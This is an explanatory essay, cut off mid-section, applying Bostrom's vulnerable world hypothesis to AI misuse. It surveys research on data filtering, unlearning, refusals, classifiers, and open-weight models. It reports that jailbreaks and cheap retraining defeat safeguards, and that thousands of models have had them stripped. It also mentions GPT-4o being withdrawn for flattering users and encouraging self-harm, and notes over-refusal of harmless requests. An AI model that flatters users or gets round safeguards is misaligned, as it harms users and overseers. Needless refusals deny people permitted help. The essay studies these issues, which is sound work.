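# Does the failure of knowledge bans lead to pervasive surveillance of AI use?

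## The vulnerable world argument and how it applies to general AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are today. He drew his examples mostly from nuclear physics and biology, but the hypothesis also provides the basis for an argument about artificial intelligence. Governments and scientists have tried for decades to keep the know-how behind weapons of mass destruction away from people who would use it. An AI system that can do research in most fields could give them that know-how or work it out afresh. Secrecy would then protect nobody, and preventing a catastrophe would require monitoring what people do with AI.

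A *knowledge ban* is any attempt to prevent a catastrophe by keeping dangerous information or skills from people, including by keeping them out of AI models or their answers. *General AI* is a system that can do research and solve problems across most fields, so its harmless abilities come with dangerous ones. *Provider monitoring* is the checks that AI companies already run on their own users' requests and accounts, and on their models' answers. *Pervasive surveillance of AI use* is monitoring that covers nearly all use of capable AI by nearly everyone, including on privately owned machines.

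The claim that the failure of knowledge bans leads to pervasive surveillance can mean two things. It can mean that once bans fail, nothing less than pervasive surveillance would prevent the catastrophe, or that societies in fact move towards surveillance when bans fail. Either could be true without the other, because a society could need surveillance and never build it, or build it piece by piece for unrelated reasons.

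### The easy nukes story

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main illustration starts with the history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

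Szilard would try secrecy first, and it would fail. He would have to tell his colleagues why they should keep quiet, which would spread the secret, because few would listen without a reason. Suppose he wins over President Roosevelt, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The physicists who lost their jobs would wonder what the danger was, and some would guess right. Employees would leak, spies would steal the secret, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery on their own.

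The government could next try to ban the ingredients. But civilization can hardly do without metal, people would hide batteries, and bits of glass would remain in the landscape for a long time. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, many cities burn, and the authorities punish possession of forbidden materials as harshly as by execution on the spot. They enforce the rules through paid informants, raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

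### What the hypothesis states

Bostrom's formal version says that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, that is, for detecting and stopping a harmful act before someone carries it out. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
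2. The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives vary widely. Many actors pursue their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He notes that a 15 per cent death toll is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu as a share of population, and that the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction, at harm bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He thinks that even people deeply suspicious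 of government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else would prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

Several kinds of technology could meet this definition. One might give states a reason to strike first, give billions of people a reason to do slightly harmful things that add up, or cause a disaster by accident. The argument about AI users relies on what Bostrom calls a *Type-1 vulnerability*, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. He says that surveilling a state's citizens does not solve the problem when the state itself has reasons to strike first.

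The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count as a civilizational vulnerability. If the same team could spend that year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, it would count, and he expects that civilization would fall within a few years. The argument depends heavily on the size of the population. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from causing such destruction, which would be over 7,000 people worldwide.

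Bostrom says it is an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### The remedies Bostrom rules out

Bostrom arrives at surveillance largely by ruling out the alternatives. Giving up technological development altogether would require ending inventive activity nearly everywhere, and he regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He prefers selective restraint, in which researchers can, for instance, avoid laser methods of enriching uranium and work on detecting disease outbreaks. This gains time but does not solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defence indefinitely.

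Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk. Bostrom reckons that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon will let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody, and he treats these as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain across about four powers of ten. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if that number lies between the residual's new size and its old one. Since a factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, the chance of this is about 0.3 out of 4, or 7.5 per cent, which is the middle of Bostrom's range.

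Censorship is "at best a stopgap measure", because someone else can independently discover even a perfectly kept secret. Controlling materials works well when a weapon needs something rare, but fails when the ingredients are already widely available. Deterrence works on most people, but even certain punishment will not deter someone willing to die for the result.

That leaves extremely effective preventive policing, along with global governance strong enough to make every state take part, since an attack could begin in any country that refuses to watch its citizens.

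Bostrom is looking for a *general* ability to survive whatever technology comes out of the urn, so he rejects any remedy that would fail against some possible technology. A rejected remedy might still be enough against a particular one, as he acknowledges. For biology, he suggests licensing, background checks for laboratory staff, and leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a machine. Whether such remedies would be enough for AI depends a lot on whether the weapons it could help people make require materials that are hard to get, like enriched uranium, or common ones, like glass and batteries.

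### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing might involve. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. When something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer over an audio link or dispatch a drone or a police unit. Automatic blurring protects some privacy, and both software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. Tags that record every screen would let the authorities read whatever people type, even if they encrypt it, including prompts to an AI model running on someone's own computer.

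Bostrom writes that if the system cost around $140 per person a year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. This holds only if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Monitoring the roughly 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would have cost $1.06 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2019) put 2018 world output at $84.9 trillion at market exchange rates and $135.4 trillion at purchasing power parity, so the system would have cost about 1.25 per cent of output by the first measure and 0.79 per cent by the second. Market rates seem the better guide to the cost of cameras and chips, which trade at world prices, while purchasing power parity suits the wages of local officers.

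Growth and inflation have since closed most of the gap. The World Bank series in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* gives $118.35 trillion for 2025 at market rates, so $140 for each of some 8.2 billion people would now be about 0.97 per cent. This matters little, because the $140 is a hypothetical price. Bostrom describes what would follow if the cost fell that far, but does not estimate the cost of the tags, the officers or the data centres.

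He also doesn't conclude that the world should build the system. He writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against surveillance and global governance. He gives one reason in favour, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and deliberately says almost nothing about the downsides, which he considers well known. Some readers missed this. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported on a talk he gave in 2019 under the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, and included his correction that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

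### Needing surveillance and drifting into it

Bostrom sketches two routes societies might take. In one, they drift toward full surveillance, even if no black ball exists. Collecting and analysing information gets easier, people find the results convenient, and each step has its own ordinary motive: targeted advertising, consumer gadgets, catching child abusers, or, in authoritarian states, suppressing the opposition. Eventually full surveillance is only "one more turn of the screw" away.

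The other route to universal monitoring is through a shock. After the ruin of a few great cities, Bostrom expects strong public support for a crash programme of universal monitoring, or even for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. But if no spectacular warning precedes the catastrophe, the political will "may never materialize". It could also come too late, since a monitoring system takes many years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he acknowledges the dangers of this plan.

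Evidence that governments are expanding surveillance does not show that they need it to prevent mass destruction. Even if they do need it, they may not get it in time.

### The argument restated for general AI

Applied to general AI, the case for watching users has four premises:

1. *Dangerous abilities cannot be separated from useful ones.* The skills that let a system help design a vaccine or repair software also let it help with a pathogen or a cyberattack.
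2. *Dangerous abilities cannot be withheld.* Whatever developers remove from a model or train it to refuse, determined users will get from that model or another one.
3. *Some users would misuse them* to attempt mass destruction.
4. *Only monitoring of use would stop those users* before they succeed.

If all four hold, preventing catastrophe requires monitoring. It requires *pervasive* surveillance only if attackers can also switch to AI use that nobody monitors. If one company ran the only sufficiently capable model, monitoring by that company might be enough.

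Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to making this argument but does not draw its conclusion. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, focuses mostly on the third premise. He observes that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that until now few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill and discipline. AI could give the loner the ability of a trained virologist, and Amodei expects that with enough people in that position, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He does not expect attacks as soon as they become possible. He also takes seriously the objection that most violent people lack the patience for a project of several months, but he thinks their impatience is weak protection.

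Amodei's position on the second premise is more mixed. He accepts that users can "jailbreak" any model, that is, trick it into giving answers its developer trained it to refuse. But Anthropic adds a classifier, an automated system that sorts material into permitted and suspect, to detect and block output related to bioweapons. Amodei reports that it has generally resisted sophisticated attacks well. In his view, then, a company can still withhold a good deal from users of its own models. This remedy makes a knowledge ban harder to distinguish from monitoring, because a classifier that withholds dangerous answers also has to examine the answers given to ordinary users.

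Others are less confident that withholding works. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they no longer think anyone can restrict AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users. The clearest problem is models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes these models as outside central control by design. This supports the second premise but weakens the fourth, because a developer who cannot control a downloaded copy cannot monitor it either.

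Amodei does not share the fourth premise. He recommends safeguards in the models, laws that begin with transparency and tighten as evidence accumulates, mandatory screening of synthetic gene orders, and defences such as air purification and faster vaccines. He warns that overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could move society towards "an autocratic surveillance state", and lists AI surveillance among the tools he most fears in the hands of governments. He takes a similar position in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where, according to Free Press Journal's *Biological risks may soon follow*, he describes cyber risks as already present and serious biological ones as possibly next. In a policy framework from the same month, Anthropic (2026) calls for testing and disclosure by developers and for public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

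Some critics reject the argument because they think the danger is small. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. Others think surveillance would do more harm than it prevents.

AI misuse would be easier to monitor than easy nukes in one respect. Szilard's imaginary secret fits in a sentence, and a person who has heard it needs no further help. Amodei worries most about an AI interactively leading an ordinary person through a long, error-prone process, much as technical support would, probably over weeks or months. Bostrom writes that the feasibility of preventive policing depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from legitimate activity. Months of questions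 to an AI give a monitor plenty of time and material to examine, though telling a plotter from a biology student may still be hard. Monitoring AI use could then replace the far more intrusive monitoring of everything people do. This advantage lasts only while the attacker needs the AI. Once somebody has written a reliable recipe that a novice can follow unaided, monitoring prompts will not catch the people who read it.

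### A simple model of the risk

A short formula helps to keep the different responses apart:

**Expected successful attacks a year = N × p × s × (1 − c)**

*N* is the number of people with access to a sufficiently capable AI, *p* is the share of them who would try to cause a catastrophe in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds if no monitor interferes. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of real attempts that monitoring stops in time.

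In an example with invented figures, a billion people have access to a general AI and one in ten million of them attempts an attack each year, which makes 100 attempts. If 1 per cent of unhindered attempts succeed, there is on average one successful attack a year. Catching 99 per cent of attempts would reduce that to one a century.

Cutting *s* a hundredfold, from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, has the same effect without any monitoring. This is the simplest objection to the fourth premise. If better vaccines or tighter control of a key material can make attempts succeed a hundred times less often, surveillance is not the only thing that would work. Whether this is possible is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between pathogens and computer viruses.

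| Response | Factor it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge ban | *s* | Would-be attackers get less help |
| Capability cap (a limit on how capable AI may become) | *s*, sometimes *N* | The best available AI gives weaker help, or fewer people can use a strong one |
| Licences and identity checks | *N* | Fewer people get access |
| Deterrence, or changing motives | *p* | Fewer people try |
| Monitoring of AI use | *c*, and *p* if people know about it | Monitors stop more attempts and discourage others |
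| Control of materials, vaccines, security fixes | *s* | More attempts fail |
| Accepting the risk | none | Society lives with the expected attacks |

Some defences also reduce the damage from an attack that succeeds, which the formula leaves out because it only counts attacks.

Progress in AI has the opposite effect. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to bioweapons. If *s* as a whole doubled in the invented example, the catch rate would have to rise from 99 to 99.5 per cent to keep attacks at one a century. If *s* tripled, it would have to rise to about 99.7 per cent.

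The formula also uses averages, so it treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed and equally easy to catch. In reality, the ablest attackers may also be the best at hiding. Amodei's examples are Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs by post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who apparently carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. A high catch rate can therefore mislead if most of the people caught would have failed anyway. If 90 of the 100 yearly attempts come from novices with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and 10 from skilled people with a 9.1 per cent chance, the expected total without monitoring is still one successful attack a year. If monitors then catch all 90 novices and 9 of the 10 experts, they stop 99 per cent of attempts, just as before, but a successful attack is expected about every 11 years instead of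 every hundred.

How high *c* needs to be depends on how much harm one successful attack does. If successful attacks happen independently at an average of one a century, the chance of a century with none is about 37 per cent. A society might decide to live with those odds if an attack would kill thousands, but they are terrible if a single one would devastate civilization. In the invented example, monitoring alone would have to catch 99.99 per cent of attempts to bring the risk over a century down to 1 per cent. About one of the 10,000 attempts made in that time would still go uncaught. A 99 per cent catch rate would achieve the same risk if other measures had cut *s* a hundredfold.

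## Why dangerous knowledge is hard to withhold from users of general AI

A knowledge ban on AI models is meant to keep *s*, the chance that an unhindered attempt at mass destruction succeeds, low. If developers could limit a model's help to what a plotter could get from a good library, nobody would need to monitor what users ask. The case for surveillance therefore depends on how badly the ban fails.

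A language model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and stores that knowledge in its parameters, or *weights*. Developers can leave dangerous documents out of the collection or try to erase the knowledge from the weights afterwards. They can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, usually with classifiers to block what the model fails to refuse. Or they can let only trusted people use the model.

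### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data looks like the most thorough method, since a model cannot repeat what it was never trained on. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on the full collection and the others on versions filtered to remove text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. A keyword list flagged any document with two or more suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder one used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

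The team measured the result with a multiple-choice test of facts that are related to bioweapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, against 25 per cent for random guessing. So the team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and ran a second version that never showed the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. Filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

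O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. Filtering remained effective more than ten times longer than the best of these safeguards. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

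This is a good result by the standards of the field, but 10,000 steps of retraining cost little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run takes about $50 of rented computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, and O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text is the hard part. The research dataset and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset might need scarcer expertise. But the documents that the filter removes were mostly public, so a patient attacker could collect many of them again, though nobody knows how good the collection would have to be.

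Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using the missing information when that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. A model with web search could find such text itself. The researchers point out that this may matter less than it seems, because anyone who can find the paper can read it without an AI. That argument is reasonable for a single fact, but it is weaker for Amodei's scenario of an AI leading a novice through months of work, where much of the help is explaining and applying papers that the novice can find but not understand.

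### Whether a strong model can work out what was removed

A filter would also fail if a model could reconstruct the missing knowledge from the rest of science, but the experiments so far suggest otherwise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, as a harmless substitute for dangerous text, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering mattered more as the models grew, whereas it should have mattered less if larger models were better at filling the gap. When the filter removed individual words and phrases, the largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power.

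Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved nearly as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only about a third as much for viral proteins. But one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and filtering made almost no difference for some others. With the excluded sequences, about $80 of computing was enough to restore the missing ability in even the largest model.

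All these models are tiny next to the best current systems, and none of them reasons at length before answering, so the trend may not hold for general AI. Models can also learn from small amounts of scattered data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filtering for quality, not safety, reports that sufficiently large models extract useful information even from very noisy data, including documents with their words shuffled. A filter that misses a small amount of dangerous material may therefore leave enough for a model to learn from.

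Strong models also discover things that were in no model's training data. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) collects research problems, including 110 recently solved ones in mathematics. For 55 of these, the published solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics. A system that can do this can presumably rediscover some of what a filter removes from its training data. But mathematics is the easiest case, because a proof can be checked without an experiment. Many facts about pathogens come from experiments, and reasoning alone can't show which of several plausible guesses is right. Hacking is closer to mathematics, because a model can find a flaw by reading code and confirm it by running a test. Developers probably can't filter out enough to prevent this and still have a model that programs competently.

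*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. It also reports mixed results from filtering. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to have a more lasting effect than filtering out a niche topic, and one attempt on OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss had little effect.

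### Erasing knowledge after training

Filtering means deciding what is dangerous before an expensive training run. *Unlearning* methods adjust the weights of a finished model so that it no longer produces certain knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with one of the strongest post-training methods, *circuit breaking*, which scrambles the internal activity that harmful material triggers and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering against ordinary questions. It also kept models from answering even when the abstract was in the prompt, which filtering cannot do.

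Circuit breaking seems to leave the knowledge in the model's weights. Further training on unrelated text, as a business might do to adapt a model to its own documents, quickly undid it. Rathi and Radford found that filtering training data was ten times more robust to deliberate retraining than a state-of-the-art unlearning method. They argue that models do not store knowledge in a way that allows one subject to be removed cleanly. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtering with circuit breaking improved resistance to several attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing text.

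Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also reveal dangerous knowledge in that reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) describes models that no longer gave the answer they were meant to forget but still revealed sensitive information in their reasoning in 19.7 per cent of the test cases. A company can hide the reasoning from its customers, but not from someone who has a private copy of the model.

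Unlearning is more useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where most users cannot access the weights. But developers have easier alternatives for those models.

### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train nearly every commercial model to decline dangerous requests. This probably stops many idle or impulsive users, but jailbreaks have defeated refusals in every generation of models, so companies add separate classifiers to check requests and answers. Amodei speaks well of Anthropic's classifier, but Rathi, who also works at Anthropic, writes with Radford that even such defences fall to jailbreaks that are easy to find. Both can be right, because a classifier can stop most attempts and still fail against a user who finds one jailbreak that works.

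In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked people without biology experience to answer difficult biosecurity questions with the help of leading models from 2025. Nearly 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. The same share of would-be terrorists would not necessarily get what they want, because many of the questions were ones that a student or vaccine researcher might ask, and the companies may have meant their models to answer them.

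Harmful and legitimate requests overlap, which is a lasting problem for refusals that better classifiers reduce only so far. The same question about a virus can come from someone planning an attack or a doctoral student, and a classifier that sees only the text has to treat them alike. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction may prevent more good uses than bad ones. One of its examples is an image generator that declined to draw Joe Biden in a funny hat.

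Neither method is much use once the weights are public. A classifier runs alongside the model, so people who run their own copy can leave it out. Casper and colleagues also count thousands of downloadable text models that have been retrained to disable their safeguards.

### Release to selected users

Developers who cannot tell from a request who is asking can find out before granting access. Anderljung and Hazell favour limiting access in this way where the possible harm is high, other measures fall short and the restriction can be narrow. A company might check its customers' identities and reserve the most dangerous abilities for hospitals, security firms or accredited laboratories.

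Filtering training data makes it easier to give dangerous knowledge only to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for those users. This relies on the model's ability to use whatever is in its prompt, which is a flaw in a downloadable model but useful here. Maiwald and colleagues mention another technique, in which developers concentrate the risky knowledge in a small part of the weights during training. They can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for a few users.

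Selective release works best against strangers with no credentials, like the disturbed loner Amodei describes. It would not have stopped Bruce Ivins, who had excellent credentials. It also excludes capable people who don't belong to a recognised institution, and the more useful the withheld ability is, the more customers will ask for an exception. Its main limit is that each company can restrict only its own model.

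### How open-weight models turn withholding into delay

A company can withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own servers. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because downloaded copies keep working whatever the developer decides. Casper and colleagues count over 3 million downloads of that model a month.

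Open-weight models can usually do whatever closed models can before long. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the gap is 6 to 12 months, but it has since narrowed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about 3 months behind the best publicly available closed models. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). An ability that a company reserves for selected customers may stay out of reach somewhat longer.

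A delay of a few months prevents only about as many attacks as would have happened in those months. In the earlier invented example, unrestricted AI help leads to one successful attack a year on average, and there would be almost none without it. A constant lag of three months would then prevent a quarter of an attack in total, and a lag of seven months a little over half of one. The reduction happens only once, because from then on attackers have the help that was available a few months earlier. The delay is much more useful if defenders take advantage of it, for example by repairing the software flaws that the closed model has found before anyone can download a model that finds them too.

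Filtering training data is the only method here that could lengthen the delay, because its effect carries over when the weights are copied. Every developer of a leading open-weight model would have to filter well, since a single strong unfiltered model would undo the effort. Outsiders can hardly tell which developers do this now, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

### How much the help is worth to a novice

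Failing to withhold dangerous knowledge matters only as much as that knowledge helps the people who obtain it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This result does not show whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work.

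AI models help novices a lot on written biology tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of these tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert score, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the participants were not yet getting the most out of them.

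The effect nearly disappeared in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading AI models, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore shows what novices could do without that safeguard.

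Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Anthropic suggested a doubling or tripling in the same period, and only a doubling falls within this range. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

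*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks and found that part of the result was due to the models often giving wrong advice. Hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply, was therefore not the only barrier. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, a step that requires only a computer. Many had in fact requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 started the manual work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate of 41 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent implied by the original count. The average novice would probably do worse than 41 per cent, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026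 no longer make these mistakes, so the null result is already a poor guide to what current models would do.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest kinds of misuse need only routine laboratory techniques, which take days or weeks to learn, and not the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. It cites as evidence the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year. But those students have teachers and teammates, which the novices in the trial did not. About 94 per cent of the novices did not finish in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and no need to hide what they were doing.

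But the five people who finished without any AI show that some novices can already do difficult laboratory work with a search engine, so even a perfect ban on AI help would not bring *s* down to zero.

### Who can still be kept from the knowledge

Withholding dangerous knowledge works fairly well today against unskilled people who depend on a commercial model. Refusals and classifiers will stop most of them, and those who occasionally get an answer will still have months of questions to ask.

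Withholding dangerous knowledge works much less well against someone who can run and retrain an open-weight model. That person has to wait a few months for an equivalent model and, if its developer filtered the training data, find text to replace what was removed. The technical skill this takes is also becoming less of an obstacle. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, describes how AI agents add to the risk by carrying out some biological design work on their own and by helping people remove safeguards.

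Trained scientists are the hardest to stop because they already know much of what a filter would remove and have good reasons to ask for the rest. AI speeds up their work, and GovAI notes that agents let experts test far more designs than before.

The second premise of the surveillance argument, that dangerous abilities cannot be withheld, is largely true for determined people with some technical skill, but not yet for everyone else. In biology, failed experiments and hard-to-get materials still stop many people who have the knowledge. Hacking requires no laboratory work, so withholding knowledge can do little more than delay attackers by some months.

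## What societies did when earlier controls on information failed

Governments have lost control of dangerous information before, and their responses are evidence about whether failed knowledge bans lead to surveillance. They are weaker evidence about whether surveillance was needed, since nobody knows what would have happened under a different policy. Nuclear weapon design, bomb-making instructions, strong cryptography and printable guns are useful cases because the harm ranges from a destroyed city to a message that the police cannot read.

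### Nuclear weapon design

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapon design secret by default. The government took this to cover ideas that private citizens worked out for themselves. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how much protection the secrecy gave. It asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. When they wanted to test a component, they described the test in writing, and the laboratory's experts told them what would have happened. They rejected the simpler type of bomb, the one dropped on Hiroshima, as too easy. By 1967 they had designed the harder type, and the laboratory judged the design credible.

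In 1979 the US government tried and failed to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, had pieced the article together from open documents and interviews. A federal judge forbade publication in March. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November.

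The difficulty of getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium keeps most people from building a nuclear bomb today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants. Inspectors check records of nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras, and they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries began to coordinate limits on what they sold. These controls monitor governments, plant operators, exporters and staff with security clearances, but not physics students.

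Control of nuclear materials began before secrecy failed, so it was not a response to that failure. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, written for the US government in 1946, proposed international control of uranium and of dangerous nuclear plants, partly in the expectation that the science would spread. The inspection agency was founded in 1957, before the Livermore experiment began. The United States has also never given up secrecy, and information about producing the material is still worth protecting. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Losing the *Progressive* case was tolerable for governments because control of materials remained as a second barrier.

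### Bomb-making instructions

The chemistry of ordinary explosives is in textbooks, so it was never secret in this way. Governments instead punish people for spreading or collecting bomb-making instructions. Since 1999, US law has made it a crime to teach bomb-making with the intent that someone use it for violence. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 goes further and punishes people who, without a reasonable excuse, collect information useful to a terrorist.

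Such laws help prosecutors convict plotters, but anyone who looks for the instructions can still find them. Al-Qaeda's English-language magazine *Inspire* published a bomb recipe online in 2010, and the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 had copies of the magazine.

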